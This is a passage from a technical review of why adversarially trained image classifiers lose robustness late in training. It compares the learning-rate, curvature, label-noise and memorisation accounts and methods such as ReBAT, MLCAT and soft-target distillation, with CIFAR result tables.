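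This test works only if the misclassified images contain features of the wrong class. To check, Wang and colleagues relabelled them with the predicted class and continued ordinary training on them. The network reached more than 55% accuracy on clean test images with their true labels, whereas training on random labels gave about 10%. The perturbations must therefore carry information about the predicted class.

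### Three checks on the false associations

If the attack can exploit false associations, it should need to add fewer features of the class it steers the network towards. Wang and colleagues attacked test images at successive checkpoints and gave the successful examples to the network from epoch 60, which had not yet overfitted. As overfitting got worse, the epoch-60 network gave the examples the same wrong label less often. This fits the prediction, but the examples may also transfer less well simply because the later networks differ more from the early one.

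The second check concerns pairs of classes. On this account, if the attack often turned training dogs into cats before the cut, the network should learn many false associations between cat texture and dogs, which should lead it to mistake more test cats for dogs. More generally, training confusions from class y to class y′ before the cut should predict a rise in test confusions from y′ to y after it. Across all pairs of classes, the correlation between these two quantities rose steadily after the cut and stayed close to zero when the learning rate was not cut.

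The third check, which follows from the second, is whether the table of confusions becomes more symmetric. Suppose the attack makes the model label 300 of the 1,000 test dogs as cats but only 100 of the test cats as dogs, with similar proportions in training. If the account is right, the smaller number should grow more, which would narrow the gap. Wang and colleagues measured the asymmetry as the spectral norm of the difference between the table and its transpose. It fell from at least 350 before epoch 100 to at most 150 after epoch 200.

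A simpler process could produce the last two results. At a high learning rate the weights move a long way at each step, so a checkpoint may happen to favour cats over dogs. Smaller steps would remove such biases. The rarer of the two confusions would then become more common and the table more symmetric, even if the model learned no false associations. Wang and colleagues report that the table becomes symmetric immediately after the cut, when robust accuracy is near its peak. A vanishing bias explains this more easily than gradual memorisation does, but the continued rise in the correlation fits their own account better.

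In a further experiment, Wang and colleagues strengthened the non-robust features in the training images by altering each image by up to 4/255 in the direction that lowers the loss. They then continued training for ten epochs from the checkpoint at epoch 100. Stronger features led to a larger drop in robustness on unaltered test images, and the drop was much smaller if the learning rate stayed high. As a control for the change in the data, they used random noise of the same size. This experiment is better evidence than the confusions because it varies the supposed cause.

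### Gradual schedules

Like Rice and colleagues, Wang and colleagues also found severe overfitting under cosine and linear schedules, after about epoch 130 of 200. On a cosine curve from 0.1 to zero, the learning rate at that epoch is about 0.027. All three checks gave nearly the same results as with step decay, so their account does not depend on a sudden cut in the learning rate.

They also tried cosine and linear schedules that gradually reach the same learning rates as step decay, 0.01 at epoch 150 and 0.001 at epoch 200. They tested a running average of the weights rather than the weights themselves. Under AutoAttack, the best checkpoint reached 50.6% with the cosine schedule, 50.7% with the linear one and 49.9% with step decay. By the end of training, all three had fallen to between 43.8% and 44.6%. Rice and colleagues had found the opposite ranking without averaging, so a sudden cut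 does not always give higher peak accuracy.

### ReBAT

If the optimiser has become too strong for the attack, one can weaken the optimiser or strengthen the attack. ReBalanced Adversarial Training (ReBAT) does the first in two ways. It cuts the learning rate by a factor of only 1.5 on ResNet-18 and 1.3 on WideResNet, and it adds a penalty that ties the network to its own weight average. With weights θ, averaged weights φ and a perturbed image x, the loss is

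$$\mathrm{CE}\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\varphi(x)\big),$$

where CE is the cross-entropy loss and the KL divergence measures how much the two sets of predicted probabilities differ. After each update, φ keeps 99.9% of its value and takes the rest from θ. A variant, ReBAT++, also raises the budget of the training attack to 10/255 after the cut.

The table gives accuracies in per cent. Robust accuracy is for the best checkpoint and then the final one, under AutoAttack at 8/255.

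| Training | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, clean (final) | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, robust | CIFAR-10, WideResNet, robust | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 84.7 | 47.5 / 42.3 | 51.9 / 45.9 | 24.8 / 19.8 |
| PGD, averaged weights | 84.9 | 49.9 / 43.8 | 52.7 / 46.3 | 25.8 / 20.5 |
| ReBAT | 81.9 | 51.1 / 51.2 | 54.8 / 54.8 | 27.6 / 27.3 |
| ReBAT++ | 78.9 | 51.5 / 51.4 | 54.8 / 54.9 | 27.5 / 27.3 |

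ReBAT almost eliminates the decline. On ResNet-18, its best checkpoint is also 1.2 points better than the best from averaging alone. An epoch takes 136 seconds, compared with 132 for PGD training, but the network peaks at about epoch 170 instead of 110.

Most of the benefit comes from the smaller cut in learning rate. With a factor of 1.5 and no penalty, the averaged network scored 50.8% at its best and 50.6% at the end. With a factor of 4 and no penalty, it fell from 50.4% to 47.0%, and even a strong penalty left a drop of 2 points. Overfitting is therefore slight at a rate of about 0.067 but considerable at 0.025, which agrees with its onset under the cosine schedule.

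The smaller cut also limits how closely the network fits the training set. At epoch 200, robust accuracy on the training images was over 80% with PGD training and 65% with ReBAT, and the robust generalisation gap fell from about 35 points to 9. Clean accuracy is also lower with ReBAT, because it normally keeps rising after the larger cut. ReBAT avoids the harmful part of the fitting, but it does not make a close fit to the training images improve robustness on new ones.

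### A bound on the robust loss that changes over time

Yuelin Xu and Xiao Zhang explain the same sequence without features, in *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?*. They start from a PAC-Bayesian bound, which limits the average loss of a whole distribution of networks instead of a single one. Let Q be the distribution of the weights at a given moment of training, which has some spread because the batches are random. Let P be a distribution fixed before anyone has seen the data. If L̂ is the robust loss on the N training images and L the expected robust loss on new ones, then with probability at least 1 − α,

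$$\mathbb E_Q[L]\ \le\ \mathbb E_Q[\hat L]+\frac1\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\frac{\beta M^2}{8N}+\frac1\beta\ln\frac1\alpha .$$

M is the largest possible loss, and β is a positive constant we can choose. The KL divergence grows as Q moves away from P or becomes much narrower than P.

Xu and Zhang then approximate the training loss near the current weights by a quadratic function. If H is the Hessian and Σ the covariance matrix of the weights under Q, the average training loss includes the term ½Tr(HΣ), which they call the curvature-weighted variance. It is half the sum, over all directions, of the curvature times the variance of the weights. Where the loss curves upward, this term is the amount that variation in the weights adds to the average loss.

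Before the first cut, the learning rate η is 0.1 and the weights jitter widely. Momentum carries over a fraction κ = 0.9 of each step to the next, and training is stable only if the curvature stays below 2(1 + κ)/η = 38. Just after the cut to 0.01, the curvature and gradient noise are nearly unchanged, but the jitter shrinks and the term falls roughly tenfold. Xu and Zhang identify this fall with the jump in robustness. The KL divergence increases as the weight distribution narrows, but only logarithmically. Long after the cut, training has moved into sharper regions, because the stability limit is now 380. The gradient noise has also grown, so the term rises again, and Xu and Zhang link this rise to the later decline in robustness.

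### When rising curvature matters

A one-dimensional case without momentum shows how the pieces of this account fit together. Let the loss be ½hw², with curvature h, and let each gradient contain random noise with variance C. Each update multiplies w by 1 − ηh and adds noise with variance η²C. Once the variance V of the weight has settled, it must satisfy

$$V=(1-\eta h)^2V+\eta^2C,\qquad\text{so}\qquad V=\frac{\eta C}{h(2-\eta h)}.$$

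The curvature-weighted variance is then

$$\tfrac12 hV=\frac{\eta C}{2(2-\eta h)} .$$

The h in front cancels because a sharper valley raises the loss more for a given jitter but also confines the jitter. Well below the stability limit, these two effects nearly offset each other, and the term is about ηC/4 whatever the curvature. Curvature matters much only when ηh approaches 2.

| Stage | η | h | C | ½hV |
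|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 0.0500 |
| Just after | 0.01 | 10 | 1 | 0.0026 |
| Curvature four times as high | 0.01 | 40 | 1 | 0.0031 |
| Noise also doubled | 0.01 | 40 | 2 | 0.0063 |
| Curvature close to the limit of 200 | 0.01 | 160 | 2 | 0.0250 |

Here, quadrupling the curvature raises the term by only 19%, while doubling the noise doubles it. Even after both changes, the term is an eighth of its value before the learning rate cut.

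Xu and Zhang's formula with momentum has the same structure, but its stability limit is 2(1 + κ)/η and it has an extra factor of 1/(1 − κ). A fourfold rise in curvature has at least as large an effect as a twofold rise in noise only if the curvature ends at 57% of the limit or higher. At a learning rate of 0.01, this requires an eigenvalue of at least 217.

### The measured spectra

Xu and Zhang estimated the 20 largest Hessian eigenvalues of a ResNet-18 at each epoch, along with the variance of the batch gradients in the same directions. Both were small before the first learning rate cut. Between epochs 100 and 150, the top eigenvalues rose about fourfold and the gradient variance about twofold. After the second cut, to 0.001, the top eigenvalue continued to rise, and test robustness fell further.

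In ordinary training, the eigenvalues also grew at a learning rate of 0.01, but they and the noise dropped almost to zero at 0.001. This could help explain why the same schedule does not harm networks trained on clean images. Adversarial weight perturbation, which penalises sharpness, kept the eigenvalues and the noise lower than standard adversarial training did.

They calculated the spread of the weights from the eigenvalues and the noise rather than measuring it, using their formula and a recursion for the period just after each cut. The calculated term therefore has to fall when η does, but the later growth in curvature and noise is a finding. The formula attributes most of the resulting rise to the noise unless the eigenvalues are near the limit. It assumes that the noise is independent across the directions of the Hessian. They checked this and found it approximately true in adversarial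 training.

A more basic problem is that the curvature-weighted variance is part of the average robust loss on the training images, which keeps falling while test robustness declines. The bound allows for a gap between training images and new ones through the KL divergence and the constants, and Xu and Zhang find that the main part of the KL divergence stays roughly constant between learning-rate cuts. The bound is therefore compatible with robust overfitting, but the growth of the curvature-weighted variance does not explain why test loss and training loss diverge.

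Xu and Zhang's experiments with batch size raise the same problem. Larger batches have less gradient noise, which should lower the curvature-weighted variance and so reduce overfitting. But robustness declined more with batches of 256 than with batches of 64. They attribute this result to the KL divergence instead, since less noise means a narrower distribution. Either term may matter, but their account is hard to refute if they can choose whichever term fits the result.

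The second cut also fits the account poorly. The calculated term again drops sharply at epoch 150, but there is no lasting recovery. This may be partly because the first cut had already removed most of the term.

### Tests that separate the accounts

Training without a cut in the learning rate can't distinguish between the two accounts, because both predict stable robustness. In one, the attack keeps pace with the optimiser, and in the other, a high learning rate keeps the curvature low. Both also predict overfitting under smooth schedules once the rate is small enough. Curvature and noise rose less in Xu and Zhang's run with a single cut to 0.01 than in their run with two cuts of a hundredfold each, which fits both accounts.

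*When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) tested Muon, an optimiser that makes the directions within each weight update orthogonal. By epochs 10 to 15, Muon had reached about 40–44% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against attacks in several norms together, compared with 25–35% for stochastic gradient descent, but robust overfitting still occurred late in several runs. The paper lists learning-rate decay as one of several causes, along with momentum, the limited number of training images and a mismatch between the training and test attacks. Xu and Zhang's formula does not cover Muon, so it cannot fully explain robust overfitting, though a similar balance of noise and curvature might apply.

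The accounts differ most clearly on the effect of a stronger attack. If the optimiser has become too strong, raising the perturbation budget in training after the cut should reduce overfitting. In Xu and Zhang's runs at 2/255, 4/255 and 12/255, larger budgets led to more curvature and more noise, so by their reasoning a larger budget should increase overfitting. Wang and colleagues tested this by training at 8/255 up to the cut and at a larger budget afterwards. The table gives accuracies of the averaged weights in per cent, with robust accuracy measured under AutoAttack at 8/255.

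| Training budget after the cut | Clean, final | Robust, best | Robust, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 84.9 | 49.9 | 43.8 |
| 10/255 | 82.5 | 50.9 | 46.1 |
| 12/255 | 80.3 | 51.0 | 47.7 |
| 14/255 | 76.7 | 50.3 | 48.5 |
| 16/255 | 73.1 | 49.6 | 48.5 |

The decline shrank from 6.1 points to 1.1. Final robustness rose by 4.7 points, so the decline did not shrink just because there was less robustness to lose. This favours the game account, although Xu and Zhang's networks used one budget throughout training. An attack that becomes stronger after the learning rate is cut may keep the training loss too high for the curvature to grow. Measuring the spectra in these runs would show whether the curvature-weighted variance rises without a matching decline in robustness.

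Wang and colleagues also varied the budget for whole runs, from 0 to 20/255. Overfitting increased up to about 10/255 and then decreased. Their explanation is that a weak attack adds few non-robust features to memorise and a very strong one prevents the network from memorising them.

Wei and colleagues attribute the same rise and fall to features that several classes share. To support this, they prove that in a linear model with three classes, training gives these features no weight once the budget exceeds a threshold, even though some weight on them would make the classifier more robust. If the budget rises only after the cut, the network has already learned the shared features at 8/255, and the theorem suggests that it should then lose more of them. The smaller decline in Wang and colleagues' runs is hard to reconcile with that. Wei and colleagues could reply that networks lose shared features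 only once the training loss is low, and a stronger attack keeps it high.

Training can also use a different kind of attack with the same budget. Robey and colleagues trained networks with the BETA attack and cut the learning rate at epoch 100, as is usual, but the networks' robust accuracy hardly declined. Even against BETA itself, the robust accuracy of the network trained with ten-step BETA only fell from 44.5% to 44.4%. A cut in the learning rate is therefore not enough by itself to cause a large decline. In the game account, BETA would count as a stronger opponent, because of either its different loss or its extra search.

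## Memorised examples and label noise as causes of robust overfitting

A lower learning rate lets a network fit its training images more closely, but fitting some images contributes more to robust overfitting than fitting others. Dong, Liu and Shang eliminated robust overfitting by removing the least stable 30% of CIFAR-10 images, but not by removing images at random. Several explanations therefore attribute it to particular images or to the labels that training assigns them.

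### Training on random labels

Random labels have no connection with the images, so a network can fit them only by memorising each image. Ordinary training does this easily. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* tests whether adversarial training can, using a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 and ten-step PGD at 8/255. With true labels, PGD training and TRADES both reached almost 100% robust accuracy on the training images. With random labels, TRADES still reached this accuracy, but PGD training failed to converge. Changing the architecture, the optimiser, the number of attack steps or the perturbation budget did not make it converge.

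The network has enough capacity, since TRADES fitted the random labels with the same architecture. TRADES includes a loss on clean images, and for about the first 25 epochs only its accuracy on clean images rose, before it learned to keep those predictions stable under attack. PGD training has to learn the labels and make its predictions stable at the same time, with a less stable gradient. It could also fit random labels when its loss combined the clean and robust losses and the weight shifted gradually from clean to robust.

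PGD training can also tolerate a smaller share of random labels. As that share increased, the gap between training and test accuracy grew steadily until training failed altogether.

The paper concludes that robust overfitting comes from memorising one-hot labels, which assign a probability of 1 to one class and 0 to all others. Some images naturally lie close to the decision boundary, and a network should be less confident about the worst perturbed versions of these images. As evidence, the paper notes that overfitting disappears at small perturbation budgets, where one-hot labels are more appropriate. It also finds that two networks trained from different random starts largely agree on which images have a high robust loss, with a rank correlation of 0.85. Difficulty therefore depends mostly on the images, but this doesn't show that their labels are unsuitable.

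### When the label no longer fits the image

Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, make this idea more precise. They assume that every image has a true label distribution, which gives the probability of each class given the image's content. An attack changes the image and may change this distribution, but training keeps the old label. The mismatch acts as label noise, even if every label in the original dataset is right.

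Suppose there are two classes, cat and dog, and 1,000 nearly identical photographs that certainly show cats. The attack makes them slightly ambiguous, so that the true label distribution becomes 90% cat and 10% dog. If someone drew new labels from this distribution, about 100 of the images would be labelled "dog". Adversarial training still labels all 1,000 "cat", so in this sense about 10% of the labels are wrong.

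The best prediction for these images is a cat probability of 0.9, which gives an expected cross-entropy loss of 0.325 under the true distribution. But the training loss keeps falling as the predicted probability approaches 1. At 0.999, the training loss is 0.001, while the expected loss has risen to 0.692.

The network still favours the right class here, so overconfidence alone does not cause errors. Errors can arise when attacked images from both classes look alike. Suppose 60 such images began as cats and 40 as dogs. To fit all 100 labels, the network has to pick out the dogs by incidental details, and it may then misclassify new images that share those details. Non-robust features have a similar effect in the game account, where the network learns to associate cat texture with dogs.

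Dong and colleagues also derive a lower bound on the amount of label noise. Let q be the average true probability of the assigned labels on clean images, so that q is 1 if no image is ambiguous. Let L limit how fast the true probabilities change with the input, and let σ_m and σ_M be the smallest and largest curvatures of the labelled class's true probability near the training images. For N images and an attack that follows the gradient of the true probability, the share of wrong labels is, with probability 1 − δ, at least

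$$\frac{\epsilon}{2}(1-q)\frac{\sigma_m}{L}-\frac{\epsilon^2}{4}\sigma_M-\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}} .$$

For small budgets, the main term grows with the budget and with the ambiguity of the clean images. This fits the findings that robust overfitting is mild at small budgets and on easy subsets of the data. The bound is uninformative for perfectly clear images, such as the cats in the example, because the main term is zero when q is 1. The bound also requires σ_m to be positive, which means the true probability must curve in every input direction. This is implausible for photographs with thousands of pixel values.

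Nobody knows the true distribution for real photographs, and a change of 8/255 rarely alters what people see in a clear photograph. To connect the argument to real networks, Dong and colleagues prove that an adversarially trained network's predictions approximate the true distribution. This guarantee depends on many training images lying close together. If nearly every image is isolated, the error bound exceeds 1, the largest possible error, and so guarantees nothing.

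### Overfitting without an attack during training

The experiments provide better support for label noise as a cause. Dong and colleagues perturbed 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once, using an adversarially trained network, and then ran ordinary training on the fixed results. The network overfitted markedly at a large budget such as 16/255. It did not overfit on the clean images, or on images with Gaussian noise of up to 80/255, a level chosen to make the test error similar. This kind of overfitting therefore doesn't require an attack that adapts to the network, and large perturbations alone don't cause it. The direction of the perturbation matters, as it would if the cause were a mismatch between image and label. The game account also predicts this, since a fixed perturbation can contain non-robust features of the wrong class.

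In ordinary training, label noise often leads to double descent as training continues. Dong and colleagues found the same in adversarial training at a constant learning rate. For a fairly large WideResNet, the robust test error fell, rose, and then started to fall again after about 1,000 epochs. For a medium-sized network it fell and then rose, and for a small one it fell throughout. Robust overfitting may therefore be the rise in the middle of a longer curve, which Rice and colleagues' 200-epoch runs were too short to reveal.

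Deliberately wrong labels have a similar effect. In *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020), adversarial error rose sharply as networks fitted more randomly labelled images, while clean test error grew much more slowly. Robust overfitting likewise harms robustness more than clean accuracy.

The label-noise account explains results at very large perturbation budgets less well. A larger budget should distort the true labels more and so worsen overfitting, yet Wang and colleagues found that overfitting became milder above about 10/255. This could be because the network can no longer fit the perturbed images and so cannot memorise their labels, but that explanation depends on the network's ability to fit the data as well as on the amount of noise.

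### Softer targets

If one-hot labels are the problem, training towards less certain targets should help. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* uses temporal ensembling, which keeps a running average p̂ of the network's predictions for each clean training image. After each epoch, the average keeps 90% of its value and takes the rest from the new prediction. Training then adds a penalty to the robust loss:

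$$L(\theta,x+\delta,y)+w\,\|f_\theta(x+\delta)-\hat p\,\|_2^2,$$

where f is the vector of predicted probabilities and w rises to 30 during training. With two classes and an average of 0.6 for the correct class, the lowest value of this loss is at a predicted probability of 0.61, whereas the one-hot label alone would push the prediction towards 1. The average can still rise over many epochs, but images that the network finds hard keep less confident targets for longer.

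The table compares this method with others for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Label smoothing moves the same share of the probability from the correct class to the others for every image. Self-adaptive training also softens the labels. Co-teaching trains two networks, each on images that the other has selected as probably well labelled. Accuracies are in per cent, with robust accuracy measured under AutoAttack at 8/255.

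| Training | Clean, final | Robust, best | Robust, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, one-hot labels | 84.8 | 47.7 | 41.8 |
| Label smoothing | 85.2 | 49.0 | 44.4 |
| Co-teaching | 82.2 | 49.6 | 48.5 |
| Self-adaptive training | 81.9 | 50.2 | 49.7 |
| Temporal ensembling | 82.8 | 50.6 | 49.6 |

Temporal ensembling reduced the decline from 5.9 points to 1.0 and raised the best robust accuracy by almost 3 points. Label smoothing reduced the decline only to 4.6 points, so softening every label equally is much less effective than giving each image its own target.

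Dong and colleagues take the targets from a second network of the same design, already trained adversarially. They divide its logits by a temperature T, which makes the probabilities more even when T is above 1, then mix the result with the one-hot label, giving the network's prediction a weight of λ. They choose the T and λ that best predict the labels of perturbed validation images, which on CIFAR-10 were T = 1.47 and λ = 0.8. With these values and two classes, a prediction of 0.70 for the correct class becomes 0.64 after the temperature change and 0.71 after mixing.

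The next table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack for the best and final checkpoints. The fixed settings, T = 2 and λ = 0.5, come from earlier work.

| Dataset | One-hot labels | Fixed settings | Chosen on validation images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 47.4 / 41.4 | 48.8 / 46.3 | 49.1 / 48.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 24.8 / 19.8 | 25.8 / 23.6 | 26.4 / 26.2 |
| TinyImageNet | 17.2 / 15.4 | 17.9 / 17.2 | 18.3 / 18.4 |

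Targets that better match the labels of unseen perturbed images thus almost eliminate the decline, as the label-noise account predicts. However, soft targets also keep the network from fitting its training images as closely, which could help for other reasons.

### Small-loss examples and MLCAT

Yu and colleagues attribute robust overfitting to training examples whose loss is small even under attack. At perturbation budgets too small to cause robust overfitting, most training images had a small robust loss, while larger budgets produced many images with large losses as well as many with small ones. To find out which group was responsible, they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 and left out images in particular ranges of loss. The network still overfitted when they removed the large-loss images around epoch 100, but not when they removed the small-loss images.

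Yu and colleagues then separated images that already had a small loss before the first learning-rate cut from those whose loss became small afterwards. The second group caused most of the overfitting. They suggest that as the network becomes more robust, the attack becomes too weak for some images, and that fitting these images further does harm.

Removing images wastes data, so minimum loss constrained adversarial training (MLCAT) keeps them. In each batch, it leaves images with a loss above a threshold ℓ_min unchanged and raises the loss of the rest in one of two ways.

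- Loss scaling multiplies each small loss ℓ by ℓ_min/ℓ. With ℓ_min at 1.5, an image with a loss of 0.1 gets 15 times its usual weight in the update. Yu and colleagues compare this to a higher learning rate for these images, which keeps the network from settling into a close fit.
- Weight perturbation shifts the weights a short way in the direction that raises the total loss of the small-loss images, and computes their loss there.

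The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, in per cent, for the best and final checkpoints.

| Training | ResNet-18, PGD-20 | ResNet-18, AutoAttack | WideResNet, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 52.3 / 44.4 | 48.0 / 42.1 | 52.1 / 46.1 |
| MLCAT, loss scaling | 56.9 / 56.9 | 28.1 / 26.9 | 35.0 / 34.5 |
| MLCAT, weight perturbation | 58.5 / 57.7 | 50.7 / 50.3 | 54.7 / 54.6 |

Loss scaling seemed to prevent robust overfitting under PGD, but the network was much less robust under AutoAttack. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the same sensitivity to rescaled logits that Hitaj and colleagues found in GAIRAT. Yu and colleagues present loss scaling only as a test of what causes overfitting, but the test is weak because a network that never becomes very robust has little robustness to lose. Weight perturbation did improve robustness under AutoAttack, but it reduces overfitting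 even when it doesn't single out small-loss images, so the gains may not depend on choosing the right images.

The threshold also covers far more than the easiest images. A loss of 1.5 corresponds to a probability of 0.22 for the correct class, so MLCAT adjusts every image whose correct class gets a higher probability than that. On CIFAR-100 the threshold is 4.0, which corresponds to a probability of 0.018, compared with 0.01 for random guessing. MLCAT is therefore more like a general limit on how well the network can fit its training images.

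*Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* (2022) supports this reading. At epoch 200, a network trained with MLCAT's weight perturbation gave the correct class an average probability of about 0.4 on the training images, and only 20% of those images had a loss below 0.5. Adding temporal ensembling did not improve robust accuracy further, as one would expect if both methods work by limiting confidence.

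### Hard images and small losses

Yu and colleagues present their finding as the opposite of the memorisation account, which blames images with a large loss. Much of the disagreement comes from the studies measuring the loss at different times. An image with a robust loss of 2.0 just before the learning-rate cut and 0.2 at the end of training has a large loss by the first measurement and a small loss by the second. If the network reduced the loss by memorising the image, both accounts can be right about it. Yu and colleagues' result that the damage comes from images whose loss becomes small only after the cut fits this reading well.

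Removing the large-loss images at epoch 100 did not reduce overfitting, which still conflicts with the view that hard images cause it. Removing the least stable images did reduce overfitting for Dong and colleagues. The two criteria may select different images, because learning stability summarises a whole run, while the loss at one epoch depends on the weights at that point, when they are still changing in large steps. Removing the large-loss images may also have left moderately hard ones in the training set. Removing images by each criterion from the same run would settle the matter.

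### The random-label test

*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* reports a more direct experiment on networks that learn from the predictions of another robust network, called the teacher. The study first identifies images that a given architecture cannot learn robustly. For CIFAR-10, it trained 60 networks of each architecture, using ten random seeds for each of six methods: PGD training, TRADES and distillation from four different teachers. It then attacked all 50,000 training images with ten-step PGD, using each network as it was at its peak robust test accuracy, before overfitting could affect the selection. An image is learnable if all 60 networks classify it correctly under attack and unlearnable if all 60 get it wrong.

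For ResNet-18, this gave 21,899 learnable and 5,217 unlearnable images, with the rest in neither group. The unlearnable group had 8,979 images for MobileNet-V2, a small network, but only 1,559 for a large WideResNet. A larger network can learn most of these images, so most are not mislabelled or meaningless.

The study then shuffled only the labels of the unlearnable images and trained a ResNet-18 with PGD. The network reached nearly 100% robust accuracy on the shuffled images, so it had memorised meaningless labels. Its robust accuracy on test images followed the same curve as with the correct labels, including the late decline. Shuffling the labels of an equal number of learnable images severely damaged test performance.

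The correct labels of the unlearnable images seem to contribute almost nothing to robustness on new images. These images stayed in the training set both times, so the test doesn't show whether they cause the decline. To test this, the study built training sets from learnable images and replaced between 0% and 20% of them with unlearnable ones. The gap between robust training and test accuracy grew with the share of unlearnable images, which is good evidence that they contribute to overfitting. They may not be the whole cause, since they make up only about 10% of CIFAR-10 for ResNet-18, while Dong and colleagues had to remove about 30% of the images before overfitting vanished.

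### Confident and uncertain teachers

This also helps explain why some teachers' soft targets work better than others'. A large teacher may be rightly confident about an image that a smaller student cannot learn robustly. Its target is then nearly one-hot, and the student can match it only by memorising the image. The study measures a teacher's uncertainty by the entropy of its predictions on the unlearnable images, which ranges from 0 to 2.3 for ten classes.

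In a comparison across five distillation methods, a confident teacher produced less robust students on average than an uncertain one. The confident teacher, with an entropy of 0.06, had a robust accuracy of 66.1% under AutoAttack. Its students ended at 40.7% on average, and their robust accuracy under PGD fell by 7.2 points from its peak. The uncertain teacher, with an entropy of 1.88, was less robust, at 57.7%, but its students ended at 50.6% and lost only 0.5 points. Over a wider collection of published models, students' robustness correlated positively with the teacher's entropy and negatively with the teacher's own robustness. However, a teacher that is uncertain about unlearnable images is probably less confident about many others too, so the benefit may not come from the unlearnable images alone.

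### Features that several classes share

Wei and colleagues explain the benefit of soft targets differently. A soft target for a car can give trucks some probability, so training does less to discourage the network from using wheels and other features that the two classes share.

To measure features shared between classes, they multiply each last-layer feature by its weight for the image's true class, then average the results over the attacked test images of that class to get one vector per class. They then add up the positive cosine similarities between pairs of these vectors. From the best checkpoint to the final one, adversarial training loses much of this total with one-hot labels but little with distillation.

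Their theoretical support comes from a linear model with three classes. Each class has one feature of its own, with weight w₁, and shares one feature with each other class, with weight w₂. All features that are present have mean μ and standard deviation σ. The loss is the highest wrong logit minus the true one, plus a penalty on large weights. Without the penalty, its average under attack works out as

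$$-w_1(\mu-2\epsilon)-w_2\Big(\mu-\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt\pi}-2\epsilon\Big).$$

Each shared feature of an image helps rule out one wrong class, and the loss depends on the wrong class that is ruled out less well. The weaker of the two shared features therefore determines the loss, and its average is only μ − σ/√π. Once ε exceeds half this value, training sets w₂ to zero. With μ = σ = 1, this threshold is about 0.22, while the class-specific feature stays useful up to ε = 0.5. Label smoothing raises the ε at which training drops the shared features.

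To prove that weight on shared features, up to w₂ = w₁, makes the classifier more robust, Wei and colleagues compare the true class with only one wrong class at a time. With μ = σ = 1 and an attack budget of 0.3, equal weights raise the chance that the true class beats one given wrong class from 65.5% to 71.4%. But a correct prediction requires beating both wrong classes, and the chance of that falls to 57.4%, so dropping the shared features improves robustness in this example. Their theoretical model also averages the loss over all possible images instead of a finite training set, so it cannot produce a gap between training and test performance. The main evidence for this account is therefore that the measured similarity falls together with robustness.

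### Clean generalisation with memorised robustness

None of these accounts explains in detail how a network can stay accurate on new clean images while being robust only on the training set. Li and Li (2023), in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, construct a classifier with this behaviour. It returns a training image's stored label for any input within the perturbation budget around that image, and gives the same output as an ordinary, non-robust classifier for all other inputs. It is perfectly robust on the training images and accurate on new clean ones, but no more robust on new images than the ordinary classifier.

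Li and Li prove that a ReLU network can represent this solution with only about N·D more parameters than the ordinary classifier, where N is the number of training images and D is the number of input values. For CIFAR-10, that is about 154 million more parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors. A classifier that is also robust on new images can require a number of parameters that grows exponentially with D, but this result is for a worst-case data distribution, and photographs may require fewer.

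Training may not lead a small network to the memorising solution even if that solution exists, so Li and Li also analyse training. As in the data model for vision transformers, one patch of each image carries a signal and the others contain random noise. Here the signal points in opposite directions for the two classes. The model is a two-layer convolutional network that raises its response to each patch to a power of at least 3.

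During training, the network first learns the signal well enough to classify clean images. The weight on the signal then almost stops growing, because the network already classifies the clean images correctly and the attack has removed nearly all the signal from the perturbed ones. Finally, the network reduces the remaining loss by memorising the noise patches of each training image.

Suppose the signal has length 10, the attack can remove 9.9 of it, and the network's weight along the signal is 0.1. If the network cubes its responses, a clean signal adds (10 × 0.1)³ = 1 to the score and an attacked one adds (0.1 × 0.1)³ = 0.000001.

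| Image | Signal | Noise patches | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| New, clean | 1 | Small, random sign | Correct |
| Training, attacked | 0.000001 | About 1, memorised | Correct |
| New, attacked | 0.000001 | Small, random sign | Close to guessing |

The result depends on a perturbation budget large enough to remove almost the entire signal. The training attack can alter only the signal patch, so the network is never trained against perturbations of the noise it memorises. The training loss must include some clean images, so the result does not cover standard PGD training. Because the theorem describes only the end of training, it explains a gap in robustness between training and test images but not why test robustness first rises and then falls.

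Li and Li's simulation reached 100% robust accuracy on training images and 17.5% on test images, with 98.5% clean test accuracy. But the attack's budget was 10, equal to the length of the signal, so the attack could erase the signal completely and no classifier could have exceeded 50% robust accuracy on new images.

### When a close fit is harmless

*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* uses a similar data model with two kinds of signal, one of which the network cannot represent. If every training image carries the learnable signal, adversarial training learns it and the robust test error approaches zero. If a few images carry only the other signal, the network memorises the noise in at least one of them, and the robust test error on learnable images is at least about 50%. An uncertain teacher prevents this for at least as long as the memorisation would otherwise take. The proof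 covers only a handful of unlearnable images, whereas CIFAR-10 has thousands, and again restricts the training attack to the signal patch.

Zhang and colleagues allow the attack to alter every patch. In their analysis, overfitting is harmless if N · SNR² exceeds a constant and the attack's budget is well below the length of the signal. For moderate budgets, N · SNR² must also grow in inverse proportion to the target training loss. Reducing that loss from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore requires ten times as many images at the same signal-to-noise ratio.

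This doesn't contradict Li and Li, whose budget removes almost all of the signal. When the budget is 99% of the signal's length, the factor (1 − τ/‖μ‖)² in Zhang and colleagues' bound on the robust test error is 0.0001, so the bound guarantees very little.

The theorem also requires each patch to have more values than roughly the square of the number of training images. For CIFAR-10, that would be at least 2.5 billion values per patch, while a whole image has 3,072. Every image in the model carries a clear signal for its class, so the model leaves out the ambiguous and unlearnable images that seem to cause robust overfitting in practice.

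## Sharp and flat minima in the weights

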